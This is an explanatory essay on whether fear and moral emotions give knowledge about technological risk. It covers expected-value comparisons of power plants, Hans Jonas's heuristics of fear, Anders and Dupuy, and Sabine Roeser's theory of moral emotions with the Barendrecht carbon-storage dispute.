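# Fear and imagined loss as sources of moral knowledge about technological risk

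## What could fear tell us about a technology that a risk estimate does not?

Engineers and regulators usually describe the danger of a technology in numbers, such as the yearly chance of an accident and the deaths it would cause. People who live near the technology often fear it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how useful this fear is as a guide. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about responsibility for modern technology, held that people discover what they value by picturing its loss. His method was to consult fear first, which he called the "heuristics of fear". Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that emotions such as sympathy and guilt can be a source of moral knowledge about risks. Psychologists who study risk have shown that feelings distort people's estimates of how likely and how large a harm is.

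### Two plants with the same expected deaths

Suppose a country must choose between two power plants of equal output. One, the rare-disaster plant, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50,000 people, and otherwise harms nobody. The other, the steady-toll plant, kills five people every year. The expected toll of the rare-disaster plant is also five deaths a year (50,000 × 1/10,000). Over forty years, the steady-toll plant will kill 200 people, while the rare-disaster plant has about a 99.6% chance of killing no one.

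The figure of five deaths a year is an expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Many analysts mean this by "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the usage to the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power from 1975, and lists four other common meanings, including the unwanted event itself, its cause and its probability. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed instead that a risk is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. They objected that multiplying probability by damage equates a rare, very damaging event with a frequent, minor one, which is "clearly not the same thing at all". By their definition, the two plants pose different risks even though their expected deaths are the same.

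Decision theorists also distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are missing or only partly known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and that an analyst who treats the probabilities as known has chosen to simplify. The steady-toll plant's figure of five deaths a year could come from a long record of accidents, but the rare-disaster plant's estimate has no such record behind it, because nobody has observed that plant for 10,000 years.

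It is plausible that most people fear a plant that risks a rare disaster more than one with the same expected deaths from smaller accidents, but people can fear an option more and still choose it. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed surveys that asked people to choose between risks with equal expected deaths, and in most of them people chose the more catastrophic option. The choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so the finding may not apply to an accident that kills 50,000. Even so, any claim that the public has a general horror of large accidents needs evidence.

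### Error, value judgement or information

On one reading, someone who fears the rare-disaster plant more has made an error. If every death counts the same and deaths add up, the two plants are equally bad, and acting on a strong preference between them can mean accepting more expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. Someone who picks the first risk to avoid the larger accident accepts twice the expected deaths (0.001 against 0.0005). A government that chose this way across thousands of decisions could expect more deaths than necessary. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a similar view in *Laws of Fear* (2005). According to the review essay *Fear of Democracy*, Sunstein catalogued mechanisms that inflate the public's estimates of risk, and wanted politically insulated experts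 to decide by weighing costs against benefits.

The fear might instead express a value judgement that 50,000 deaths at once are worse than 50,000 deaths spread over 10,000 years. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* compares a train fire at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and which the regional governor called a catastrophe, with the 552 deaths on Austria's roads in 2010, which few people would call a catastrophe. One justification for the difference is that some losses destabilise whatever surrounds them. An accident that kills 50,000 people may also deprive a region of its hospitals, employers and local government, and the survivors lose the people who would have helped them recover. This part of the judgement is compatible with expected value, since the analyst only has to count harms besides deaths. Sunstein himself reasons this way about the largest disasters. Rheinberger and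 Treich quote his comparison of a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected deaths are equal, but Sunstein would prioritise the catastrophic problem because he thinks losing 200 million people harms a society far more than a million times as much as losing 200.

A stricter version of the judgement holds that concentrating deaths is bad in itself, even after the analyst has counted every side effect. This version conflicts with expected value and is harder to defend as a general rule. Rheinberger and Treich compare two travel problems. The US President and Vice President fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four, facing four aircraft of which one is defective, should board the same plane. Each member's chance of survival is the same either way, and flying together nearly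 removes the chance that some will have to mourn the others. At least in these cases, whether it is better to spread or concentrate a possible loss depends on what the loss would destroy.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, defend public fears on broader grounds. They argue that cultural worldviews influence both the public's and experts' risk assessments, and that a commitment to democracy rules out dismissing the public's assessments as mere failures of reasoning. This argument concerns who has the authority to decide, and it does not show that any particular fear is sound. A community could sincerely hold a worldview and still be wrong about the facts of a power plant.

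Fear may also carry information about the estimate itself. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who worried about scenarios the analysts had not thought of. They concede the point and propose adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios, with its own probability. This can change the estimate substantially. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysts of the rare-disaster plant have overlooked a route to failure, and that such a route would make the yearly chance of disaster 1 in 100. The expected toll then rises from five deaths a year to almost ten (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 500), with about half of it due to the possible overlooked route.

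Unease about the plant is evidence of this sort only if it responds to something relevant. It could come from a neighbour's memory that the operator once concealed a leak, which the engineers' model may leave out, but unease that comes only from a frightening film adds no such information. Kaplan and Garrick also reply to the critic that whatever a country builds instead of the reactor will have unlisted scenarios too. Worry about the unknown therefore favours the steady-toll plant only to the extent that its record leaves less room for surprises.

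These readings can all be true of the same person, who may overestimate the chance of an accident, be right to care about the survival of a town, and have good reason to distrust the operator.

### Affect, emotion and dread

Fear is one of several related kinds of feeling. Affect is the simplest, a quick feeling that something is good or bad. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) calls the habit of judging danger by such feelings the "affect heuristic". An emotion is more intense than affect and has an object, as when one is angry at someone or afraid of something. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) counts the accompanying thoughts, bodily changes and tendencies to act as part of an emotion. A mood is milder and need not be about anything. Dread is fear of a grave harm that might happen.

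Where the fear comes from matters as much as how strong it is. Psychologists call a feeling integral when the decision at hand arouses it, and incidental when it comes from elsewhere. Lerner and colleagues give the example of an investor whose fear of losing money is integral to the choice between investments, while nerves about a speech that evening are incidental. For the power plants, a resident's dread of a reactor accident is integral, and anxiety about a sick parent is incidental. Only the integral fear could reveal anything about the plant. But people find it hard to tell the two apart in themselves, because incidental feelings usually affect their judgement without their noticing.

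An integral fear can also mislead, even though it concerns the right object. A traveller who drives because they are afraid of flying, for example, has chosen the more dangerous way to cover the distance.

### Three jobs that fear might do

Arguments about whether fear is reliable often fail to distinguish between several things that fear might do. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) lists four roles for affect in judgement. It can serve as information, as a spotlight that directs attention, as a motive for action, and as a common currency for comparing unlike things. For fear of a technology, these four roles reduce to three.

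Fear might show what is valuable, which is the role Jonas had in mind for it. A resident who dreads an accident at the rare-disaster plant is probably picturing a particular school and street, not the number 50,000, and may realise only then how much those places matter. An official who works from a table of deaths and property damage could miss such things, because someone has to recognise that a thing is worth protecting before it can go into the table.

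Fear might also set how much weight a harm gets. Someone comparing the town with the five yearly deaths can use the strength of their feelings as a rough common scale. This scale can be wrong even when fear correctly shows what is valuable. For example, dread may alert a person to the worth of the town but lead them to give it far too much weight against five deaths a year whose victims nobody has pictured.

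Fear can also move people to act, which knowledge of a danger does not always do. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites the 2010 BP oil well accident in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed several near misses. The crew had these warnings but hoped that a disaster would not happen on their watch. More fear might have made them stop work, though a strict rule about near misses might have had the same effect.

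None of these roles for fear involves estimating a probability. Paté-Cornell insists that a risk analysis should rest on facts and stay independent of the decision maker's preferences, which enter only later, when someone decides what to do. A defender of fear can accept this division and argue that fear belongs in the later stage. In practice, though, a frightened person may be unable to keep the two stages apart.

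### A judge without dread

One way to find out what fear contributes is to imagine a judge without dread, meaning a person or machine that can describe a catastrophe and estimate its probability but does not fear it. The judge may know everything an engineer knows about the rare-disaster plant, and a good deal about fear as well. Lerner and colleagues distinguish the emotions a person predicts from the emotions a person feels while deciding. The judge could accurately predict that survivors would grieve and that neighbours lie awake, but would feel no such emotions itself.

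Such a judge might still have a firm aim of keeping people alive, whether from instruction, a sense of duty or design. It must also have an attitude to risk, because any ranking of the two plants gives some weight to the extreme outcome. A ranking by expected value alone gives 50,000 deaths exactly 10,000 times the weight of five. Paté-Cornell raises this problem for artificial intelligence that advises on risk. An expected value is not enough for a decision maker who puts extra weight on the worst outcomes, so the system's risk attitude has to match that of the person it advises, and the system has to be transparent enough for people to check.

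The judge would therefore need a substitute for each thing fear does. Other people could tell it what is valuable, a formula could set the weights, and a standing rule could trigger action. It is an open question whether these substitutes would work as well as fear, or better. Answering it requires a standard of good weighing that does not assume from the start that either the frightened person or the calm one is right.

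Accurate probabilities are one such standard. A good judge estimates a risk at 1 in 10,000 when the evidence supports that figure, allows for scenarios nobody has listed, and does not raise the estimate because the outcome is horrible.

Another standard is that concern should be proportional to the size of the loss. Someone equally troubled by 5,000 deaths and by 50,000 has failed to take 45,000 deaths into account. The size of the loss can depend on more than the number of deaths. For example, someone can count the end of a town as a further loss, beyond the deaths of its residents, and still respond in proportion.

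The last standard is whether a judge notices moral features that probability and severity leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so a judge who only minimises expected deaths must expose the one person. Many people would call that unfair. Consent matters too. If the five who die each year at the steady-toll plant are well-paid workers who understood the danger, and the 50,000 who live beside the rare-disaster plant never had a say and get none of its electricity, then equal expected deaths do not make the two plants morally equal. A judge without dread could get every number right and never ask whether the neighbours agreed, while a frightened neighbour would probably ask at once but might also believe that an accident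 is ten times likelier than it is.

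## Why did Hans Jonas think we learn what we value by imagining its loss?

Jonas made his case for fear in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. The book was widely read in West Germany and, according to Ferguson's *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025), influenced the country's Green Party. Its argument begins with a claim about how technology has changed human action, which Jonas had already made in a 1972 lecture. His method of consulting fear came later and addresses a problem the lecture left open.

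### From longer reach to a duty to know

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) starts with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. In it, people plough the earth and fish the sea without exhausting either. As long as people saw nature this way, Jonas argues, they had no reason to feel responsible for it. Ethics dealt with how they treated each other. Its rules, such as loving one's neighbour, assumed that the person acting and the person affected were alive at the same time and usually close by. Anyone of good will knew enough to follow them. Nobody blamed a person whose well-meant and well-considered act had bad effects much later.

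Modern technology breaks these assumptions. Its effects can spread across the planet, outlast the people who cause them and be irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that earlier generations have already changed. Experience is then a poor guide, because nobody has faced the new situation before.

People would need foresight to match this much power in order to use it responsibly. Jonas holds that they cannot have such foresight, because knowledge of how to do things grows faster than knowledge of what will follow. Engineers can build a machine long before anyone knows what a century of using it will do. Jonas thinks ignorance of remote effects is no longer an excuse, as it once was. In his view, people with such power have a duty to find out what they can and to admit what they cannot find out, and they should treat their remaining ignorance as a reason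 for restraint.

That last step needs a further premise, since the alternatives to a technology have unknown effects too. Jonas favours restraint because modern technology could end humanity, and he proposes a new imperative to protect "the permanence of genuine human life". He concedes that someone could break this rule without contradicting themselves. Kant tests a moral principle by whether a person could consistently will everyone to act on it, and a generation could consistently will its own happiness even if that meant there would be no later generations.

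By the end of the lecture, Jonas has argued for a duty but found nothing to make people feel it. He says fear can restrain people when the consequences would affect them personally, but it fails for distant prospects, which matter most and usually look innocent at the start. Awe of the sacred might do better, but nobody can summon religious faith just because ethics requires it. "And here is where I get stuck," he told his audience. In the book, he tries to extend fear to the distant cases by deliberate effort.

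### Learning from what we recoil from

Jonas uses fear as a heuristic, or aid to discovery, because he thinks people recognise what is bad more quickly and surely than what is good. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes Jonas's conclusion that "moral philosophy must consult our fears prior to our wishes".

The imagined loss does not have to be likely. Jonas uses hypothetical cases to find principles nobody has stated yet, whereas lawyers and moral theologians use them to test principles they already hold. One of his examples is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a society that conditions its citizens to be content. A reader who recoils from that society may learn that they care about more than contentment, whether or not such a society ever exists.

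Unlike learning what we value, deciding whether to ban a technology depends partly on how likely the harm is. Jonas saw this difficulty. In the Spanish translation of his book, *El principio de responsabilidad* (Jonas, 1995), two consecutive section headings describe knowledge of mere possibilities as sufficient for finding principles but apparently useless for applying them in politics. He tries to solve this problem with a rule that bad forecasts take priority over good ones, but that rule needs its own defence.

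Jonas derives two duties in the same chapter. The first is to picture the distant effects of technology, which takes science as well as imagination. He hoped for a "comparative futurology" that would work out where different courses of action might lead. The second is to summon a feeling that fits what one pictures. This is a separate duty because a person can clearly picture the fate of people in the distant future and remain unmoved, having no ties of love or shared life with them.

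Dinneen explains the kind of fear Jonas wanted by contrasting it with the fear of violent death, on which the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes built his politics. That fear overcomes people whether they want it or not. Jonas thought it might be enough to prevent nuclear war, since everyone can imagine dying in one. He worried more about a gradual catastrophe caused by rising production, consumption and population, whose victims would mostly be other people. For this he wanted a "spiritual" fear, which people cultivate by choice and feel on behalf of others. A resident who lies awake worrying about the rare-disaster plant does not need Jonas's method, but fearing for the people who will live near its buried waste in a thousand years takes deliberate effort.

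Ferguson distinguishes three ordinary meanings of "you ought to be afraid". It can mean that fear fits the facts, that it would be useful, or that a good person would feel it. Jonas's text supports all three, but Ferguson thinks Jonas also makes feeling the fear itself a duty. The obvious objection is that nobody can have a duty to feel fear if people cannot feel things on command. Ferguson answers with Aristotle's account of fear, in which a person imagines a coming harm and sees and judges things differently as a result. People can choose to dwell on a harm in a way that may change what they feel. This makes the duty coherent but also weaker, since someone who dwells on the harm honestly and still feels nothing has presumably fulfilled it.

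### Anders and Dupuy on why knowledge is not enough

Günther Anders, a German philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, had described this failure of feeling two decades earlier. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), "The Obsolescence of Man", he called it the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. He argued that people can now make things whose effects they can neither imagine nor feel. A bomber crew, for example, cannot mourn the hundred thousand people it can kill. Like Jonas, Anders wanted people to stretch their imaginations deliberately, and he called on them to fear on behalf of later generations.

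Anders and Jonas differ over what people lack. Anders thought people knew the danger but didn't feel it. His main example was the atomic bomb, and nobody needed a new science of forecasting to know what it would do to a city. Jonas thought that for slow and cumulative harms people lacked the knowledge too, which is why picturing the effects comes first among his duties. Anders's gap between knowledge and feeling is also a difficulty for Jonas's second duty, to summon a fear that fits those effects. If human feeling has an upper limit, nobody can feel enough fear to fit the end of humanity, and people can at most feel somewhat more than before.

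The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy drew on both men in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), and his position is known in English as enlightened doomsaying. He thinks the main obstacle to preventing a disaster is that people may have good evidence it is coming and still not believe it, because it seems impossible until it happens. Dupuy proposes treating the disaster as a fixed part of the future and reasoning back from it, so that people believe in it strongly enough to prevent it.

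This is paradoxical, since a disaster that people prevent was never a fixed part of the future. Jonas's warnings have a milder form of the same problem. The abstract of his symposium paper *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to become a "Cassandra in reverse". Nobody believed Cassandra's true prophecies, but Jonas wanted people to believe his and so make them false. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his complaint that it would be deeply unjust to mock alarmists afterwards because things turned out well.

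Jonas can avoid the paradox by making his warnings conditional. "If we carry on like this, the fishery will collapse" can be true even if people stop and the fishery recovers. A conditional warning is also enough to discover what people value. Dupuy's stronger method, seeing the disaster as certain, is useful only if conditional warnings fail to move people, and people who train themselves to think this way stop estimating how likely the disaster is. With either method, a disaster that a warning prevented may look the same afterwards as one that was never going to happen, so the alarmist needs evidence besides the good outcome.

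### Why fear is only the first word

Jonas called the heuristics of fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for the good, but "surely not the last". Fear makes people notice the duty to protect humanity, but the duty rests on Jonas's theory that living things have value in themselves. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, stresses that the duty does not rest on fear at all, and corrects a commentator who thought it did.

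Jonas's theory starts from metabolism. An organism, unlike a stone, has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to continue existing. Jonas infers that even the simplest organism has a purpose, which is to go on living, and that purposes therefore existed in nature before human minds did. He then claims that the ability to have purposes is good in itself, and that a world with purposes is far better than one without them. Human beings have a special place in the theory because only they can take responsibility for other living things. If they died out or lost this ability, no responsibility would be left in the world, so their first duty is to make sure that human beings capable of responsibility continue to exist.

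Jonas models this duty on parents' care for a newborn, who can give nothing in return. He uses this example to answer the objection that future generations have no rights because they do not exist yet. The parallel is imperfect, since the newborn does exist, but it shows that people accept some duties without expecting anything back.

The weakest step is the claim that purpose is good in itself. Jonas says we grasp this by intuition, and Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas admits that his argument "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, judges that Jonas assumes a rational metaphysics is possible but fails to establish this. One can agree that every organism, including the plague bacterium, strives to survive and still deny that this makes its survival good. Readers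 who reject this step can still use imagined loss to discover what they care about, but they will need another argument that those things deserve protection.

Jonas put fear before hope because he thought his own period needed caution, but he wrote that other periods need encouragement. He justified this emphasis with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more prone to. By that reasoning, a society already too frightened of new technology should consult its hopes more. Jonas was arguing against the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who in *The Principle of Hope* had called hope superior to fear because fear is passive. Jonas's German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The Principle of Responsibility"), echoes Bloch's. But Jonas accepted that nobody acts without hope, and Franzini Tibaldeo notes that he wanted fear to inspire the courage to take responsibility, never to paralyse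 people.

### Testing the method on the genetic alteration of people

In his 1972 lecture Jonas called the genetic control of future people the most ambitious dream of technology. He mostly asked questions about it, such as who would design these people, by what standards, and whether anyone has the right to experiment on them. He also worried about behaviour control, including drugs that would make schoolchildren want to learn. Together, these worries suggest a test case in which a government alters embryos so that the next generation is healthy, cheerful and unable to question an order.

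If a generation were altered so that crime fell, fewer people were ill and surveys found record satisfaction, an analyst who counted only deaths, illness and reported happiness would approve. Most readers would probably recoil. Since there is less suffering than before, they seem to fear the loss of people who can judge for themselves and answer for what they do. Asking the altered generation would not help, because they are happy as they are. Claremont Review of Books quotes Jonas's reply to a similar case, in which descendants have lost their dignity and do not mind. He says the descendants' silence would be "the gravest accusation", because earlier people may have manufactured their wishes. In this example, imagining the loss reveals a value that the satisfaction survey would miss.

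Now suppose the alteration only removes a mutation that causes a fatal childhood disease. Some people recoil from this as well, and others feel relief. The recoil could come from a sound worry about side effects in every later generation, or from unfamiliarity. We can't tell which from the feeling alone, so we have to name the feared loss and check whether the alteration would cause it. A parent can also imagine a loss on the other side, the death of a child if the government forbids the treatment. Imagining losses shows which values are at stake in this case, but not how to choose between them.

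Jonas came closest to using the method in 1972, when he discussed the extension of life. He argued that if people abolished death, they would have to abolish births too, leaving no young people and nobody seeing the world for the first time. Imagining this loss is instructive because few people would otherwise think of newcomers as a benefit of mortality. Jonas admitted to a "noticeable bias" and said he was only raising a question. A reader could learn from his argument that newcomers are valuable and still doubt that this is a good enough reason for anyone to die at eighty.

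### Attachment and the status quo

Fear of losing something shows that a person is attached to it, not that it is valuable. A slave owner who dreaded abolition could have learned from his dread how much he cared about his estate and rank, but not whether they deserved protection. A piece in the Claremont Review of Books asks a related question, whether people can safely take their norms "simply from the extreme threats" they face. A version of the difficulty appears in an earlier book by Jonas, in a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, where he says that a diagnosis of sickness implies some idea of health. People who recoil from an imagined future likewise draw on values they already have, some of which may be bad.

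Jonas can reply that the slave owner has the wrong kind of fear, because he fears for himself and the method calls for fear on behalf of others and of humanity as a whole. He can also repeat that fear is only a starting point, and that a theory of value has to confirm what it suggests. This second reply depends on that theory, which is the part of his philosophy he did least to prove. Without it, people would have to test their fears in other ways, for instance by asking whether they would still want to protect the thing if they were among those harmed by protecting it. The slave owner's fear fails that test. Most of the justification then comes from the test, though fear still helps people notice the value they need to test. The method will also miss harms that frighten no one, and Jonas warned that the most serious harms tend to have innocent beginnings.

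According to Franzini Tibaldeo, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who favours using technology to improve human abilities, criticises Jonas as conservative. The "reversal test", which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006, shows how this criticism can work. Under the test, someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something considers whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is best. For example, someone who fears the effects of much longer lives should say whether shorter lives would be an improvement. If not, they may simply be attached to the lifespan they are used to.

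Jonas's remarks about mortality are open to this criticism. His concern for human judgement and responsibility is easier to defend, because he objects to enhancement partly on the grounds that people may be unable to undo it. A society can stop using a drug that turns out badly, but if it breeds out the ability to question orders, there may be nobody left who wants that ability back. The reversal test allows for this answer, since irreversible harm is a reason for caution even if the present is not ideal.

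### Fear as a tool of government

In the 1972 lecture, Jonas doubted that representative government could protect future people, because it responds only to present interests. In his book he went further and considered whether an ecological crisis might call for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny", and whether its rulers might need what Plato called a noble lie, a falsehood told for the good of the city. The historian Richard Wolin drew critical attention to these passages, and the political theorist Kerry Whiteside reads Jonas's argument as leading to eco-authoritarianism.

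Dinneen defends Jonas by reading his passages on tyranny as a use of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes tyranny so that people will dread it and consume less voluntarily, before a crisis leaves them no choice. Franzini Tibaldeo also thinks Jonas was being provocative and raised eco-tyranny only as something to avoid, since his ethics puts human freedom first. Jonas did write that the truth, however grim, might inspire ordinary people as well as a few leaders, and he called this "the better hope".

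Other passages fit the defence less well. Jonas wrote that the solution lay in restraint, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". He also compared in some detail how well communist and capitalist states could impose austerity, under headings that included "the advantage of totalitarianism". He then criticised actual communist states for worshipping technology and economic gain themselves. The most natural reading is that he considered tyranny an evil but would accept it as a last resort. That position is milder than Wolin's charge suggests, though it concedes more to tyranny than Jonas's defenders allow.

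Even if Jonas's defenders are right about what he intended, a government could misuse the method. Dinneen himself places the heuristics of fear "one step removed from the noble lie", because it tends to blur the line between the worst case and the truth in public debate. An unlikely disaster can harmlessly help people discover what they value, because they know it is only an illustration. But if a government presents the same disaster as a forecast, citizens may accept restrictions because of a danger that hardly exists. Dinneen also cites Marianna Gensabella Furnari's objection that the noble lie defeats its own purpose, because people have to take on responsibility freely. Franzini Tibaldeo thinks fear does good only when people discuss it in public, where they can at least ask who drew up the scenario and how likely it is.

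## Can an emotion be a perception of what is morally wrong with a risk?

Jonas treated fear as a starting point that a theory of value would have to confirm. Sabine Roeser gives emotions a larger part in moral knowledge. She thinks that someone who feels indignant about a risk may be perceiving an injustice, much as someone who looks at a wall perceives its colour. She relies less on fear than on moral emotions such as indignation, guilt and sympathy, which concern right, wrong or another person's welfare.

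### What laypeople consider besides deaths

Roeser's theory addresses a puzzle in the psychology of risk, which *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012) takes from the work of Paul Slovic. When Slovic and his colleagues asked laypeople how many deaths various technologies cause each year, the answers came close to the experts' figures. But laypeople and experts disagreed about how risky the technologies were. The experts treated the two questions as nearly the same, while the laypeople also considered other things. Slovic's team eventually listed eighteen of these, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether its benefits and burdens are fairly distributed, and whether there are alternatives.

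Moral philosophers had raised many of the same points against cost-benefit analysis, and Roeser concludes that laypeople understand risk more fully than experts who count only deaths. For instance, she defends laypeople's special concern about catastrophes. A country can keep making its roads safer, whereas a nuclear meltdown may be impossible to stop and may harm people for generations. This is a reason to prefer the plant with a steady yearly toll to the plant with a rare disaster. But an analyst could account for this without emotion, by estimating how far the yearly toll will fall.

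The puzzle arose when later studies found that laypeople's judgements of risk depend heavily on how they feel. If feelings are unreliable, laypeople's broader idea of risk looks unreliable too. Roeser answers that laypeople notice unfairness and lack of consent because they are emotional. The studies show that laypeople are emotional and that they care about fairness, but not that one explains the other, since a person can object to an unfair arrangement on principle without feeling much. To connect emotion with noticing unfairness, Roeser needs a theory of what emotions are.

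### Why Roeser rejects the two systems

Many psychologists accept dual process theory, which divides thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast, intuitive and effortless but often wrong, and System 2 is slow, analytical and more reliable. The theory usually places emotions in System 1 and treats System 2 as the way to correct them.

Roeser argues that moral emotions do not fit this scheme. Guilt includes both an unpleasant feeling, its "pangs", and the belief that one has done something wrong. Someone who admits a fault without pangs does not feel guilty, and neither does someone who feels bad but sees nothing to regret. For Roeser, the feeling and the belief are aspects of a single state. In the slides for a talk, *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies*, she suggests that emotions belong to both systems or to neither, and wonders whether they might be a "system 3".

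The dispute matters for ethics because of research by the psychologist Joshua Greene. He reported that people use emotional parts of the brain when they judge that an act fails to respect someone, and more rational parts when they weigh costs and benefits. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer inferred that cost-benefit judgements are superior because they come from reason. Roeser replies that a judgement is no worse for involving emotion, and she thinks the same findings show the limits of cost-benefit analysis. Each side assumes its own view of how reliable emotions are, so brain scans can't settle the dispute.

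Roeser's main evidence is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients who lost their capacity for emotion through brain damage. (She places the damage in the amygdala, but Damasio's best-known patients had damage to part of the prefrontal cortex.) The patients kept their intelligence and still knew in the abstract that lying and stealing are wrong, yet they treated other people inconsiderately and took reckless gambles in the laboratory. If this description is right, people need emotions to behave well from day to day, but it doesn't follow that emotions are how people know that a policy is unjust.

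The failure of the two-system scheme also does not make any particular emotion trustworthy. If indignation contains a belief, that belief can be false. Roeser's essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, *Uncertainty Risk and Moral Emotions*, matches emotions to the features of a risk they help with: sympathy to the unfair distribution of risks and benefits, indignation to risks that people have not agreed to, and fear to threats to well-being. Emotions can also count in favour of a technology, as when enthusiasm draws attention to its benefits.

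### Indignation at Barendrecht

The Dutch government once planned to store captured carbon dioxide at Barendrecht, where experts assured worried residents that there was no risk. In *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk*, Roeser and Pesch (2016) describe a local debate where two ministers told the audience at the start that its views did not really matter because the decisions were already final. The audience was furious, and the government eventually withdrew the plan.

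The residents may have been indignant about the procedure, since the ministers had refused them a say in something that affected their homes. They had excellent evidence of this refusal, because they had just heard it from the ministers. They may also have resented that one town had to live beside the store while the whole country benefited from lower emissions. Whether that was unfair depends on further facts, such as whether other towns carried comparable burdens and whether Barendrecht would be compensated. Many residents were presumably also afraid of a leak, but their indignation is not evidence about the risk of one, since a government can force a safe store on people who don't want it.

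An official who missed the meeting but heard that a hall full of people was furious would have good reason to find out what had happened. But once the official had read the minutes, the ministers' own words would establish that the residents had no say, and the fury would add little to that case.

The residents could also have been mistaken. They might have misheard the ministers, which a transcript would show. They might have applied a bad standard, such as that no town should have to accept a facility for the common good, which would rule out most public works. Or their anger might have come from an earlier quarrel with the government.

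One way to check is to ask whether the residents would object if ministers treated another town the same way. The question became practical when planners moved the project to Groningen, a less densely populated province, where people said they did not want to be the "drain of the Netherlands". Barendrecht residents who had perceived a wrong done to people without a say had reason to worry about Groningen too, while those who were simply relieved may have been defending an interest, which is legitimate but is not the same as perceiving an injustice.

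### Correcting emotions, alone and in company

Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead people and are harder to correct than poor eyesight, which glasses can fix. When an emotion rests on a factual mistake, the remedy is better information, but this doesn't always work. Someone can read the safety statistics and still be afraid of flying. Roeser therefore recommends presenting facts in an "emotionally accessible" way, for example by drawing attention to a technology's benefits when people dwell on its small risks. This advice needs care, because advertisers could use much the same method to manipulate people.

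Roeser thinks other emotions can help correct an emotion that is morally mistaken. An engineer who is enthusiastic about a design can imagine being one of the people it might injure. Someone who fears terrorism can practise compassion for innocent people whom harsh security measures would harm, perhaps by reading fiction about such people. People also have feelings about their feelings, such as shame at their own envy, which can prompt them to reconsider. In *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, Roeser and Steinert (2023) describe emotions as both something to reflect on critically and a tool for doing so.

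Roeser is more cautious about fear and disgust than about sympathy or indignation, because they can easily express a phobia or a prejudice. But she does not think fear always comes from ignorance, and she points to a finding that scientists worried more than the public about nanotechnology. Since the scientists presumably knew more about it, ignorance can't explain their worry. However, the finding doesn't show that fear helped them discover the risks, because they may have learned about the risks before they became worried.

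In her slides, she says science and statistics should protect people from probability neglect, the tendency to react to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. She proposes that moral emotions should protect them from what she calls "complexity neglect", in which a simple calculation leaves out something that matters morally.

Roeser and Udo Pesch, a colleague at Delft, turned these ideas into a procedure for public debates, which they call emotional deliberation. It is meant to avoid two mistakes. One is the "technocratic pitfall", where officials dismiss people's emotions as irrational, as they did in Barendrecht. The other is the "populist pitfall", where officials treat the emotions as final and give way without discussing them. Roeser's example is Groningen, where politicians dropped the plan for lack of public support before a real debate had begun. Roeser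 and Pesch also criticise existing forms of participation, such as citizens' juries, for favouring people who have learned to argue in a detached style, often at the expense of working-class communities.

In their procedure, experts and residents sit together as equals, at a round table if the group is small. The moderator asks people what they are afraid of, under what conditions they would be less worried, and how they would solve the problem if they were in charge. Participants respond to each other as well as to the experts, who supply facts without dominating the discussion. The decision must still be open, and the organisers explain in advance how they will use the results.

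The question about conditions is especially useful because the answers can reveal what a fear is about. A resident who would feel safer with independent monitoring probably distrusts the operator. One who asks for a thicker seal is worried about the engineering. One whom nothing would reassure may have a phobia or may object in principle to the choice of the town, and the moderator would have to ask more to find out which.

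Roeser and Pesch expect this procedure to produce morally better decisions that people are more willing to accept. They support this with arguments and the Barendrecht case, but no trial comparing their procedure with others. Barendrecht is weak support because the ministers broke the most basic rule of consultation. An ordinary public hearing with an open outcome might have prevented the uproar without anyone discussing their feelings. The procedure also depends on who takes part. Roeser points out that nuclear waste will burden people for thousands of years, but those people can't attend, so someone else would have to feel sympathy or indignation for them, which Jonas thought took deliberate effort.

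### The 2020 symposium

Roeser's book *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2017) gives the fullest version of the theory. In 2020 the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published commentaries on it by the philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm, Sven Nyholm and Steffen Steinert. Roeser's reply to them (2020) has the same title as the book.

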